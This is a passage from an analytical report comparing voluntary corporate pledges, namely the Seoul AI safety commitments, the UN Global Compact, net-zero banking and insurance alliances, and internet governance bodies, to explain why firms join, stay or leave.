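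Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, are the closest match, since both are large Chinese developers under the same regulators. Their scores differ by 0.01. But *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that 17 Chinese developers made a similar pledge at home, so a Chinese firm missing from the Seoul list may still have promised much the same thing.

Signatories may score higher than other firms after signing because of a selection effect, in which firms that already scored higher were more likely to sign. Suppose, with invented figures, that signatories score 70 and other firms 40. If signatories scored 60 before the pledge and the others 30, both groups improved by 10 points and the pledge made no difference. Measuring its effect would require scores for both groups from before the Seoul summit, and nobody appears to have collected them on the same scale.

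The best evidence that the Seoul commitments changed what companies did is that nine signatories without a framework at the time of the summit have since published one, while neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has. A public deadline gives a company's safety staff a reason to demand a decision from their managers. But Magic and Nvidia signed only three days before the deadline, so if they met it they must have been preparing already. Lawmakers in the EU and California were also moving towards requiring such frameworks, so a company that expected this had good reason to write one even without the Seoul commitments.

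## Statistical studies of the UN Global Compact

The AI pledges have too few signatories for statistics to separate one motive from another. UNESCO's agreement has eight and the Seoul commitments have 20. A common rule of thumb for statistical models of a yes-or-no choice is about ten joiners per factor, so testing liability, influence, reputation and government pressure would require about 40 joiners, plus a larger group of similar firms that stayed out.

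The UN Global Compact has enough members to study statistically. The UN launched it in 2000 as a voluntary pledge on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. More than 20,000 companies from 162 countries have signed up, according to *The 2023 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2023). Like the AI bodies, the Compact can't fine anyone. Researchers have studied its membership for two decades.

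### How firms join and how the Compact expels them

A company joins the Compact by having its chief executive write to the UN Secretary-General, expressing support for it and promising to advocate it publicly, according to Turengano's *UN Global Compact* (2002). The Compact's principles come from texts that governments had already agreed, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It began with nine principles and added a tenth, on corruption, in 2004. Members pay an annual fee that rises with revenue to a maximum of $20,000, according to Thrall's *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responsiveness* (2020). Tobacco manufacturers are the only companies that cannot join. *United Nations Partnerships With the Alcohol Industry* counts at least 14 alcohol producers that have joined, including Diageo and Heineken.

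Each member must also publish a yearly report, the Communication on Progress. In it, the company restates its support, describes practical steps it has taken and gives any measurements of the results. The UN sets no targets and does not check the reports. The Compact accepts complaints about "systematic and egregious abuses", but its website lists neither complaints nor outcomes, as Berliner and Prakash noted in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2014).

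The Compact expels companies for failing to report, regardless of their conduct. At first it expelled a company after four years without reporting, and in 2009 it cut this to two. Georg Kell, then its executive director, said in 2010 that the Compact "does not make judgments" and had deliberately kept the entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn. By 2007, when it had more than 4,000 members, the Compact had removed 600 companies, according to ENN's *U.S. Firms Wary of UN Responsible Business Compact*.

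Small firms lose their membership far more often than large ones. Garza's *U.S. Companies Drag Their Feet on UN Global Compact* reported in 2013 that the Compact had removed 19 of 277 large American companies (7%) and 62 of 268 small and medium-sized ones (23%). These percentages are approximate because the two groups add up to more than Garza's total of 499 American participants. A small firm that sells only at home gets little from a UN pledge and has few people to write the report. Companies from countries with well-functioning public institutions are also less likely to lose their membership.

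Expulsion is therefore poor evidence of bad conduct, because it depends on whether a firm files its report. Even a careful firm is expelled if it stops filing, and a heavy polluter that files stays in. The same caution applies to firms that drop off the OECD's list of Hiroshima reports.

### Which firms join

Company size is the most consistent predictor of joining. Bennie, Bernhagen and Mitchell (2007), in *The Logic of Transnational Action*, studied the world's 2,000 largest companies and treated joining as a form of political activity, more visible than lobbying but less directly useful. Larger and more profitable companies were more likely to join, as were mining, oil and other extractive companies, which are exposed to criticism from environmental and human rights campaigners.

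A firm's record also matters, though less obviously. *Using the Threat of Scrutiny* (Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell, 2013) followed 2,019 listed companies in 41 countries from 2004 to 2008. None had joined the Global Compact before the period began, and 109 joined during it. The study used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, with each factor measured a year before the decision. A company's average chance of joining in any one year was 1.73%.

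Companies that did more environmental damage were more likely to join the Global Compact, as were companies that already disclosed more. A firm's yearly chance of joining rose to about 2% if it published figures for an extra ten percentage points of the environmental measures relevant to its industry.

The researchers also measured misleading disclosure, defined as the share of relevant environmental measures a company publishes minus the share of its environmental damage those measures cover. A hypothetical company that publishes six of ten relevant measures, covering only 20% of its damage, would score 40 points. An increase of one standard deviation in this score (27 points) cut the yearly chance of joining by nearly a third, from 1.73% to 1.19%.

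Heavy polluters tended to join the Compact, but firms that hid the worst of their pollution tended to stay out. Kayser and colleagues explain this by the attention that joining brings, since campaigners may look into a new member's past. The deterrent was stronger for smaller companies, which fewer people were already watching, and in countries with strict financial reporting standards, where a misleading statement has worse consequences for a company.

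Of the findings in these studies, the result for reporting standards comes closest to supporting the liability explanation, though it could reflect fear of bad press rather than fear of a lawsuit. It also weakened in a model that grouped companies by country. The evidence for an effect of activists is no stronger. The 2013 analysis found no significant effect from the number of environmental groups in a company's home country, but a later version, *Supply chain screening without certification* (Kayser, Maxwell and Toffel, 2014), found one with only 24 more firms in the sample.

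*What types of U.S. companies join the United Nations Global Compact?* (Watne, 2010) tested the role of legal trouble more directly by comparing 70 American companies that had joined with 70 that had not. Companies with more litigation documents on file at the US Securities and Exchange Commission were more likely to join, as were larger companies and manufacturers. Past compliance with environmental law made no difference.

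Watne's result suggests that heavily litigated companies were more willing to join, the opposite of what would be expected if fear of lawsuits kept companies out. It is consistent with companies joining to repair their reputations. But SEC cases mostly concern what a company tells its investors, so a company with a long record of them could still worry about lawsuits from others, such as trade unions. Watne's sample is also small, and because half of it consists of joiners by design, it cannot show how likely any company was to join.

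Where a company is based makes a large difference to whether it joins the Compact, though researchers disagree about why. Mitchell and Thissen-Smits (2013), in *Corporate citizens and the UN Global Compact*, analysed participation in 145 countries. More businesses joined in democracies and in countries where countervailing groups (organisations that can push back against business) had also joined. Neither a country's relationship with the UN nor the political strength of its environmental interests mattered.

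That contradicts the 2007 study, which Mitchell co-wrote and which found more joiners in countries that supported the UN. It is also hard to reconcile with Kayser and colleagues' finding that companies were more likely to join if their home country belonged to many intergovernmental organisations. The later study covers more countries, but it compares national totals, which can hide differences between companies.

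The evidence on civil society looks contradictory as well. In separate work, Berliner and Prakash found that the Compact spread more slowly in countries with close ties to international campaign groups, many of which criticise it. Perhaps companies expect attacks if local campaigners oppose the Compact and some goodwill if those campaigners belong to it. It is also possible that unions and charities join because local companies already have.

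### Why American firms held back

In 2002 only about two dozen of the Compact's 500 or so members were American, although half the companies on Fortune's list of the world's largest were. The gap was still present in Elliott and Ko's *My Club Runneth Over*, which studied 1,304 companies worth at least $5.3 billion each. Their estimates imply that, before April 2019, an otherwise average company had about a 35% chance of being a member if it was from outside the United States and about 6% if it was American. Size therefore does not explain American firms' reluctance to join.

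Concerns about unions and lawsuits may explain why some firms stayed out of the Compact. Its third principle asks companies to uphold freedom of association and recognise the right to collective bargaining. Garza reports that Dow Chemical resisted joining because it thought this would make it look pro-union and invite lawsuits from activists, and that General Electric held back because activists were pressing it over its anti-discrimination pledges. Garza does not quote either company or cite a document, so these accounts are second-hand.

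The worry about unions is plausible because the Compact asked more of employers than American labour law does. The law lets an employer campaign against a union as long as it does not threaten or bribe workers, but the Compact's guide for business said, "Employers should not interfere in workers' decision to associate". A company that signed and then lawfully opposed a union drive would have contradicted its own pledge. A letter to Kell, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said that American multinationals in particular struggled to understand what this principle required, and asked for a reading that took account of employers' freedom of expression.

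Kasky v. Nike added to the legal worries, and the American Bar Association responded with a model letter for American companies to use when joining, worded to make their signatures harder to use against them. American participation still lagged in 2013, so either the letter did not reassure companies or lawsuits were not the main obstacle.

Kell gave a different explanation in 2007, saying that big American corporations were wary because they thought a company could sign up without taking any practical steps. In 2002 his colleague Gavin Power had blamed poor communication, saying that American companies had not understood what the Compact was. Both men were defending the programme they worked for, and a company that feared lawsuits might not have told a UN official.

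Weak enforcement can't explain the American gap by itself, because the rules were the same for everyone and European companies joined in large numbers. Kell's explanation would hold only if American customers or investors were harder to impress with a weak pledge than European ones. Labour law and the ease of suing a company vary by country, which favours the legal explanation.

But more than 53% of S&P 500 companies reported under the Global Reporting Initiative in 2012, even though its specific, measurable indicators are more useful to a plaintiff than the Compact's flexible report. A general fear of disclosure would have kept these companies out, but a narrower fear of endorsing union rights would not have, because companies reporting under the Initiative describe their practices without endorsing a principle. The Dow account fits this narrower explanation best.

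### What investors make of membership

Janney, Dess and Forlani (2009), in *Glass Houses?*, examined how stock markets reacted when multinationals announced that they had joined the Compact. Share prices could rise or fall, because membership may improve a company's reputation and attract customers, but it also commits the company to yearly reports that its critics can read.

In France, investors have valued membership of the Global Compact, but the companies that joined looked the least risky, so investors may have been rewarding the type of company that joins. *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth* examines similar American schemes. It reports that share prices fell when companies announced joining Climate Leaders, a government programme for cutting greenhouse gases. The fall was larger for fast-growing companies and those with weak corporate governance.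 There was no significant reaction when companies joined Ceres, whose environmental commitments are more general. Investors apparently expected the specific promise to cost money and the general one to change little.

Membership can also become valuable for reasons that have little to do with reputation. In April 2019 the ratings company S&P launched an index of large American companies that meet environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria. Funds that track the index buy shares in every company in it, so inclusion can raise a company's share price. S&P excluded companies that scored in the bottom 5% on alignment with the Compact's principles. Elliott and Ko asked whether American companies then became more likely to belong to the Compact than companies from other countries, which were not eligible for the index.

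They used a difference-in-difference model, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period, here from 2016 to mid-2023. The first row of the table gives their estimates, and the second row follows from their published coefficients.

| Company's home | Chance of membership before April 2019 | Chance after | Increase in percentage points | Chance after divided by chance before |
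|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.2% | 10.6% | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Elsewhere | 35% | 42% | 7 | 1.2 |

Elliott and Ko conclude that the index drew American companies into the Global Compact, but this holds only when the increase in membership is measured in relative terms. In percentage points, membership grew more among companies that could not get into the index. Although both measures are valid, the effect is hard to rely on because its sign depends on which one is used.

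The timing also raises doubt, because in 2019 S&P's test was a data provider's rating of alignment with the Compact, which a company could pass without joining. S&P's questionnaire did not count membership itself until 2022. Anything else that made American companies more interested in ESG investing after 2019 would also look like an effect of the index. Elliott and Ko did check that membership in the two groups had been growing at similar rates before April 2019, which rules out the objection that the groups were already diverging.

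The study helps with a puzzle in club theory, which implies that a pledge loses value as more firms join. The Compact has kept growing for more than 20 years, although many observers consider it weak. An outside institution that ties money to membership could keep a club attractive even when it has many members.

### What members do after joining

Researchers call it ceremonial adoption when a company signs for appearances and changes little. According to Kayser and colleagues, Kell believed that 85% of participants were not truly committed to improving. Selection effects make ceremonial adoption hard to measure.

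In an early study, Bernhagen and Mitchell (2010) compared Global Compact members with non-members among the world's 2,000 largest companies. Members were more likely to have a human rights policy and to appear on a list of the 100 most sustainable corporations. However, the study did not correct for differences that existed before the companies joined, and a written policy is easy to adopt.

Berliner and Prakash followed 2,950 listed American companies, 42 of them Global Compact members, from 2000 to 2010. They used investment analysts' yes-or-no ratings of "strengths", such as recycling programmes and human rights policies, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions and controversies over working conditions at suppliers. Strengths are generally cheap to acquire, while concerns are expensive to remove. Earlier research had found that the environmental concerns track actual pollution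 and the strengths do not.

Even before joining, future members had more strengths and more concerns than other companies. After joining, they gained more of both than non-members did. The table shows the estimated effect of membership under four methods, in standard deviations.

| Method | Strengths | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Change within each company, compared with non-members | +1.45 | +0.71 |
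| The same, with members matched to companies of similar size and profit | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| The same, matched within the same sector | +0.89 | +0.36 |
| Instrumental variables | +5.08 | +3.53 |

In the first row, a member gained about 1.1 extra strengths and half an extra concern. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took cheap steps but avoided expensive ones, and still benefited from the UN's good reputation.

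The last method tries to isolate the part of the decision to join that came from imitating others, using the number of companies in the same sector that had already joined in the United States and seven other countries. This works only if those companies' decisions have no other connection to the firm's own conduct. An industry-wide scandal would break this assumption, because it would lead competitors to join and also add to the firm's concerns. The estimates are several times larger than the others, which is a reason to trust them less.

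Analysts may also examine members more closely and so find more to criticise. Berliner and Prakash tested this and found extra scrutiny of members' strengths but not of their concerns. They could not rule out that companies join when they expect bad news, in which case the concerns would have risen even if they had not joined. With only 42 members, a few such companies could shift the average.

Membership may affect how companies respond to critics. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit, collects allegations against companies and asks them to reply publicly. Thrall (2020) analysed these data for the largest multinationals and estimated that members were at least 14.6% more responsive than non-members, with a margin of about five points either way. The published version, Thrall (2021), also finds a significant increase. Members often mentioned their UN connection in their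 replies, even when it had nothing to do with the allegation.

Replying publicly to an accusation draws attention to it and puts the company's version on record, where a lawyer can use it against the company. Members still replied more often than non-members, which does not suggest that joining makes companies more cautious about what they say. Thrall thinks the UN's good standing makes replying less risky for a company's reputation. Another possible explanation is that companies already inclined to speak publicly are more likely to join.

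Ownership may also matter. Boston College's *The effectiveness of United Nations Global Compact (UNGC) participation* reports that private firms had significantly fewer environmental, social or governance incidents after signing, and that the effect depends on the type of owner. Firms that sign for appearances can also change over time, as their staff learn what the principles require and outsiders see more of what the firms do. These findings suggest that not every member is a free-rider, but none shows large improvements in expensive areas at big listed companies.

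### How far this applies to AI developers

The samples leave out the companies most relevant to AI. Kayser and colleagues excluded software, computer services and internet firms because environmental reporting matters less in those industries. Berliner and Prakash's ratings reward recycling and penalise toxic waste, but have no category for releasing a model without testing it. The nearest equivalent for AI, independent grading of companies' safety practices, covers only a handful of firms over a few years.

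Models of this kind also treat each company's decision as mostly independent of the others, which is reasonable for thousands of firms in different industries. But the leading AI developers watch each other closely, and organisers often announce their signatures together, so the 16 companies on the first Seoul list may have made far fewer than 16 independent decisions.

The two kinds of scheme also recruit differently. Almost any company may join the Compact, so a company that hasn't joined has in effect chosen not to, even if it gave the matter little thought. The Compact's low American membership is therefore better evidence of reluctance than the absence of most AI developers from UNESCO's list, which may only reflect whom UNESCO approached.

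Kayser and colleagues' finding about visibility probably carries over best to AI, because it depends on public attention rather than the type of product. Fear of exposure deterred small, little-known companies more than prominent ones, which critics were already scrutinizing. Frontier AI developers are extremely visible, so a bad record should do little to keep them from signing a general pledge. Most have signed several, including some that later fell short of their promises.

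Watne's finding on legal exposure is harder to apply to AI developers. The litigated companies in that study faced the SEC, whereas AI developers face consumer protection agencies, state governments and nonprofits that want to stop their work altogether. A developer might sign more pledges to improve its image, as Watne's result suggests, or fewer because it already has too many statements to defend. The Dow case suggests that the wording of a pledge may also matter. Dow objected to one principle that conflicted with how it dealt with unions, in an otherwise general text. An AI company could likewise refuse to sign a mostly vague set of commitments because one of them conflicts with its practices.

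A place in a stock index is no incentive for a company whose shares do not trade, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral were all unlisted when they signed in Seoul. Government contracts could give them a similar incentive if buyers gave credit for filing a Hiroshima report, as Bogen and colleagues proposed. Elliott and Ko's results offer some support for that idea, but the S&P episode shows how the incentive could fail. If buyers reward membership without checking conduct, companies have good reason to file a report but little reason to change anything else.

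## Climate alliances that firms joined and then left

The Global Compact studies compare different firms, so selection effects could explain their results. When a firm joins a body and later leaves it, the firm and the body are roughly the same at both dates, so its departure is more likely to be caused by something that changed in between. The Seoul commitments have no recorded withdrawals, so the best cases of firms joining and then leaving come from finance.

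Around 2021, banks, insurers and asset managers (firms that invest other people's money) formed several UN-backed climate alliances. Members promised to align their lending, insurance or investments with net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Like the Seoul signatories, they joined voluntarily and set their own targets within a common framework.

| Alliance | Started | Membership | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
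| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance | 2021 | 30 insurers at its height, none of them American | Closed in 2024 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | April 2021 | Nearly 150 banks at its height | Members voted to close it in October 2025 |
| Net Zero Asset Managers initiative | December 2020 | Once included 18 of the 20 largest American managers | Suspended in January 2025; relaunched in February 2026 without the 2050 goal |

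### The insurers

Club theory predicts that firms will distrust a sponsor that may tighten the rules after they join. Race to Zero, the UN campaign that approved membership criteria for the alliances, tightened its rules in June 2022, when it announced that financial firms would have to restrict support for fossil fuel projects within a year. By September several American banks had warned that the new rules might force them to leave over antitrust concerns, and the campaign quickly softened them, according to Rives and Barrett (2023). The threat to leave gave the banks influence over rules they had already accepted.

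The insurers' alliance was cautious too. According to Slaughter and May's *Does antitrust law stand in the way of Net Zero Alliances?*, it decided not to ban members from insuring new coal projects after lawyers advised that a ban could be anti-competitive. In January 2023 it gave members six months to set emissions targets.

Munich Re, a German founding member that mainly insures other insurers, left on 31 March. Munich Re (2023) said that insurers could do little collectively "without exposing ourselves to material antitrust risks", and that it would pursue its climate goals more effectively alone. Zurich and Hannover Re also left that spring.

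On 15 May the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of 23 Republican-led states wrote to the alliance's members, demanding documents and threatening legal action. Twelve of the remaining 28 members left in little more than two weeks, including AXA, which chaired the alliance. By 7 June the alliance had only 14 members, including only two of its eight founders, Aviva and Generali.

Of the first 15 insurers to leave the industry's climate coalition, only Munich Re publicly explained why. Insurance Journal's *Breakup of Insurers' Climate Coalition Driven by U.S. Regulation Fears* (2023) reports the explanation that industry executives and former officials gave Reuters for the rest. American states regulate insurers, so the state governments threatening them also had power over their licences and business. Most of the insurers that left had large American operations. Some left even though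 lawyers had assured them that they were not breaking US antitrust law.

### The banks

The banks had received a similar threat earlier. In October 2022, 19 Republican attorneys general demanded documents from six American banks about their membership of the banking alliance, according to Mondaq's *Large insurance companies leave Net Zero Insurance Alliance*. The big American banks remained members for another two years.

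Six major US banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance within five weeks of each other, soon after Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024. On 27 November, 11 Republican-led states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, and cited their membership of climate groups as evidence. Goldman Sachs left the banking alliance on 6 December, followed by Wells Fargo, Citi, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, and finally JPMorgan on 7 January 2025. *With JPMorgan gone, all major US banks have now left* (Rives, 2025) reported that none of them gave a reason. Canada's six largest banks left early that year, and some Japanese banks did too.

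In April 2025 the remaining members dropped the requirement to align their business with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. The Dutch bank Triodos left in protest because the rules had become too weak. Departures stopped, then resumed with HSBC in July and UBS and Barclays in August. Barclays said that "with the departure of most of the global banks", the alliance no longer had the membership to support its plans, as AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reported.

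The alliance suspended its work on 27 August and closed on 3 October after a vote. Trellis' *With a key alliance in limbo, banks are risking ‘zombie’ net-zero targets* had counted 20 departures since December, which suggests that well over 100 banks were still members. Only a small share of members had left, but they included a large share of the famous banks that made membership worth having. The alliance's guidance on setting climate targets remains public, so a bank can still use the method without making a joint commitment with its competitors.

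### The antitrust argument

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but it generally allows a company to make the same decision alone. Republican attorneys general argued that insurers who agreed not to cover oil and gas companies were running an illegal boycott and driving up prices.

The states' case against the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street concerns their large stakes in competing coal companies. The states allege that the three firms used those stakes together to make the companies produce less coal and so raise its price.

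Many lawyers doubted the antitrust argument against the alliances. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, thought the accusations against the insurers had no merit. *Allianz decides to leave Net-Zero Insurance Alliance* reports that legal experts told Reuters such a case would be hard to make. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who headed the two federal antitrust agencies under President Biden, told a Senate hearing in September 2022 only that net-zero commitments got no special exemption.

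No court has ruled that joining a climate alliance is illegal. The closest ruling came on 1 August 2025, when a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss most of the states' claims against the three asset managers. According to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the judge cited the firms' joining a climate initiative within the same period, and their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change", as signs of a possible agreement. At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims are plausible. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) notes that the judge did not find that the firms had conspired at the climate groups.

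Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $29.5 million and agreed not to take part for five years in any organisation that requires climate commitments from its members. BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the case. In March they asked the judge to remove the claims that rest on harm to electricity buyers, arguing that those buyers are too far removed from coal.

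The states may struggle to prove that the asset managers caused the harm. S&P Global (2025) reported that broader economic and logistical forces seem to have held back coal production. Michigan had a similar problem when it accused oil companies of the opposite, colluding to delay the move to clean energy. A court dismissed that case in September 2026 because it was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused consumers to pay more (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Nixes Michigan’s Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil*).

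Vanguard's case also shows that leaving gives a firm limited legal protection. The firm stops adding to the evidence against it, but its past membership can still be used in court. Vanguard left the asset managers' group in December 2022 to make clear that it "speaks independently", but the states sued it almost two years later. They also argued that the defendants' withdrawal from Climate Action 100+, another climate group, did not end the harm to competition, according to Claims Journal's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025).

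Lawyers advised clients to keep alliance commitments optional, accept no penalties for missing a goal and share no commercially sensitive information, but did not generally tell them to avoid alliances. Slaughter and May also suggests talking to antitrust agencies that give informal guidance, and excluding "problematic" jurisdictions from an agreement where possible.

When the asset managers' net zero group relaunched in February 2026, the American firms T. Rowe Price and Wellington signed through their European and British entities, according to Insurance Journal's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026). If they had objected to the goal itself, they would have had no reason to sign anywhere.

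### Separating the causes

The attorneys general made much the same argument to insurers and banks, but the insurers left within weeks and the banks stayed for two years. The strength of the legal argument therefore can't explain the difference. State regulation explains it better, because states regulate insurers, while mainly federal agencies oversee the big banks. An insurer that expected to win in court could still leave, because fighting the states that regulate it would be expensive whatever the outcome.

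The industries differ in other ways, though. Insurers had a July 2023 deadline for setting targets, so leaving also saved them that work. Market share may have mattered too. The insurers' alliance represented about 15% of global premiums, but its share of reinsurance (insurance for insurers) was probably much higher, because several of the largest reinsurers belonged. Munich Re stayed in a separate alliance of asset owners, saying that its members held a smaller share of their market. That fits a real concern about antitrust law, and Munich Re left the insurers' alliance six weeks before the 23 states sent their letter.

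By December 2024, the antitrust accusation against the banks was two years old, and the alliance's rules had if anything become looser, since a March 2024 guideline favoured independent targets. Control of the federal government, however, was about to change. The six banks left before Trump took office, so they were anticipating pressure, not obeying an order. But the Texas lawsuit also came between the election and Goldman's exit, so the timing alone cannot separate the effect of the lawsuit from that of expected government pressure. Liability and government pressure were closely connected in any case, because government officials were threatening to sue.

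Campaigners offer a third explanation. Quentin Aubineau of BankTrack, a nonprofit that monitors banks, told Trellis that politics was "only a pretense" and that the first banks to leave were among the largest lenders to fossil fuel companies. The 65 largest banks' fossil fuel financing rose from $707 billion in 2023 to $869 billion in 2024, and the American banks were members for nearly all of 2024. This growth made the promise more awkward to keep, which could explain why banks wanted to leave, but not why six of them left in the same five weeks.

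American, Canadian and Japanese banks left first, followed by British and Swiss banks with large international businesses. No large EU bank had left as of late August 2025, but Trade Treasury Payments reported that five large EU banks, including BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank, were reconsidering their membership.

The law also differed. The European Commission published guidance in 2023 on how competitors can cooperate on sustainability without breaking antitrust rules. Britain's competition authority went further, taking a more permissive approach to climate agreements. It gives the example of an agreement among financial firms not to finance or insure fossil fuel projects, which is close to what American states called a boycott.

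HSBC and Barclays left despite this, so the position of their home government cannot explain their choice. Both do business in the United States. ESG Today's *Insurers Exit Net Zero Insurance Alliance as U.S. Political Pressure Builds* quotes the UN's environment programme as saying that the insurers leaving were "particularly those with significant US business and exposure". As in New Delhi, the government that influenced a firm's choice was often that of a country where the firm sold its services.

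Departures from the alliances led to more departures. Some insurers with very little American business also left in late May 2023, which unnerved the remaining members. Each departure made membership less prestigious and the remaining firms easier targets. Barclays said it left because other members had. Reputation therefore mattered in these cases, but mostly by spreading the exits after political pressure had started them.

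Weakening the commitments did not reverse the departures. HSBC, UBS and Barclays left after the banking alliance had relaxed its rules. More than 250 asset managers signed their alliance's new text, which drops the 2050 goal, but NYU Stern's *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) found no top-tier American firm among them. For these firms, membership itself had become the problem, regardless of what the text required.

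Leaving also brought some rewards. A 2021 Texas law bars state bodies from contracting with companies that the state considers hostile to fossil fuels, and BlackRock was on the resulting blacklist. BlackRock left the asset managers' group in January 2025, and by August Texas had taken it off the list. *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that by 2026 the firm's chief executive was appearing beside the governor to announce a $30 million gift for training electricians. Other clients objected to BlackRock's lack of support for climate action, and in September 2025 the Dutch pension fund PFZW withdrew nearly $7 billion for that reason.

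### Who kept their targets

Most firms left the alliances without formally dropping their climate goals. Munich Re kept its targets, and the French insurer SCOR announced limits on insuring new gas fields on the day it left. Of the 20 banks that had left by September 2025, all but Wells Fargo appeared to be keeping their net-zero pledges. Wells Fargo abandoned its 2030 targets in February 2025.

If firms left because they feared joint liability, one would expect them to keep their individual targets, which carry much less antitrust risk. But a firm that wanted fewer obligations would also keep a distant target that nobody enforces.

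Membership in the alliance apparently made little difference to banks' published climate policies between 2024 and 2025. *State of the Banking Transition 2025*, a London School of Economics study (Brochard, Diaz Puerto and colleagues, 2025), scored those policies on dozens of yes-or-no questions. Of the scores for the 26 banks assessed in both years, 95% did not change. Some banks replaced words like "commitment" with "ambition". Average scores fell most in Europe and North America and rose slightly in Japan, even though Japanese banks had left the alliance and most large European ones had not. Morgan Stanley, which left, set six new targets between the two audits.

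TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), the next report in the series, found that banks had reduced their climate ambition over three years, and that none of those it had followed throughout had set a new 2030 target in 2026. Climate targets in general have been mostly stable, with 92% of the 4,062 governments and companies in Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) keeping the same or similar status. Banks may be weakening their targets because they no longer answer to an alliance, or for the same political and commercial reasons that led some of them to leave it.

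### What carries over to AI pledges

AI developers also compete with one another, so their antitrust risk depends on what they promise together. The table compares the climate alliances with the Seoul commitments and with the joint slowdown of AI development that some company leaders called for in September 2026.

| What raises the antitrust risk | Climate alliances | Seoul commitments | Joint AI slowdown |
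|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors limit output together | States allege this for coal | Each firm sets its own limits | Yes |
| Competitors refuse the same customers | States alleged this for insurance | No | No |
| Terms are compulsory | Deadlines, but firms chose their own targets | A deadline, with no penalty | Depends on the text |
| Members hold much of the market | About 15% of global insurance premiums | Most leading developers | Most leading developers |

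The Seoul text looks fairly safe on most of these points, except market share. If Munich Re considered the risk material in an alliance with 15% of premiums, lawyers for the leading AI developers have more reason to be careful. The judge in the Texas case also counted joining at about the same time, for a shared moral reason, as a sign of possible agreement. Sixteen developers announced the Seoul commitments on one day, and several of their leaders have publicly described the same catastrophic risks. A plaintiff alleging a secret agreement to slow down could use both facts.

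The analogy between climate alliances and AI pledges fails in some ways. The alliances put pressure on other companies, mainly coal, oil and gas producers, which state governments were ready to defend. AI pledges mostly restrict the signatories' own products, so no comparable industry is asking politicians to break up the agreements. Users who want a more powerful model could complain, as the subscribers who sued four developers in September 2026 did, but they are much weaker opponents than a coal-producing state.

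AI firms also face different political pressure in the United States. Officials threatened banks for joining a climate group, whereas the White House gathered AI executives to sign a safety accord, and California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Official approval does not protect firms legally, just as UN backing did not protect the climate alliances, and a later administration could withdraw it. For now, though, an American developer has less reason to treat membership itself as dangerous than a bank had in late 2024.

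An AI firm that regrets signing the Seoul commitments can also rewrite its safety framework and remain on the list of signatories, because no government has asked firms to renounce the commitments. The banks had to choose publicly between staying and leaving because officials were asking about their membership. If governments did press AI firms to withdraw, a developer might copy T. Rowe Price and sign through a European subsidiary, but that signature would mean little if the American parent trains the models and decides when to release them.

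## How firms chose among internet governance bodies

Internet governance is a useful case for studying how firms choose among bodies, because four bodies share the work and each has different rules about who makes decisions. Engineers write technical standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). ICANN, a nonprofit corporation, manages domain names. Governments negotiate treaties at the ITU, and the UN's Internet Governance Forum only hosts discussion.

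| Body | Who has the final say | What a firm can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | A steering group of engineers | Pay staff to write drafts | Nothing by email; from $950 for a week at the July 2026 meeting |
| ICANN | Its board, with governments as advisers | Vote on domain name policy through business seats | Free meetings; $185,000 per new domain ending in 2012 |
| ITU | Governments on treaties; governments and paying members on standards | Submit proposals and chair groups | 31,800 Swiss francs a year for standards work |
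| Internet Governance Forum | Nobody, as it makes no decisions | Speak and organise sessions | Free |

If firms choose mainly for influence, they should invest most where they have a say over decisions that matter, and resist moving those decisions to a body where they have none.

### Who writes the internet's standards

The IETF dates from 1986 and has no members. Anyone may join a working group, as *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) explains, and company staff take part as individuals. Anyone may also post a draft, but a working group has to adopt it before the IETF can publish it as a standard, and companies don't have to use the standards it publishes.

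A firm can pay an engineer to work on an IETF draft for years, but it can't buy a vote. The typical document took 469 days from first draft to publication in 2001 and 1,170 days in 2020, according to *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021). Firms therefore spend far more on these engineers' salaries than on meeting fees.

They also traced the authors' employers. In 2020 about 12% of authors worked for Cisco, which makes network equipment, 7.1% for its Chinese competitor Huawei and 3.8% for Google. Microsoft's share had fallen from a peak of 3.3% to 0.7%. The ten largest employers supplied 35.4% of authors, up from 25.6% in 2001. This comparison probably overstates the growth, because the same ten firms seem to be counted in every year and Google did not appear in the data until 2006, which lowers the 2001 figure.

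*Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, covered 6,940 organisations up to 2023. The number of individual participants had fallen, but the concentration of activity among organisations was roughly stable. According to their slides, the researchers knew the employers of only 41% of participants.

In the IETF's 2025 community survey, 53.3% of respondents came from business, 22.2% from academia and 8.3% from government. Corporate Europe Observatory estimated a similar business share for the European AI standards committee. Google, Huawei and Intel are among the main donors to the IETF's endowment. Critics accuse companies of capturing the IETF too, by paying people to take part "as individuals". But the IETF keeps its mailing lists and drafts in public archives, so outsiders can check who wrote what.

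### Business seats at ICANN

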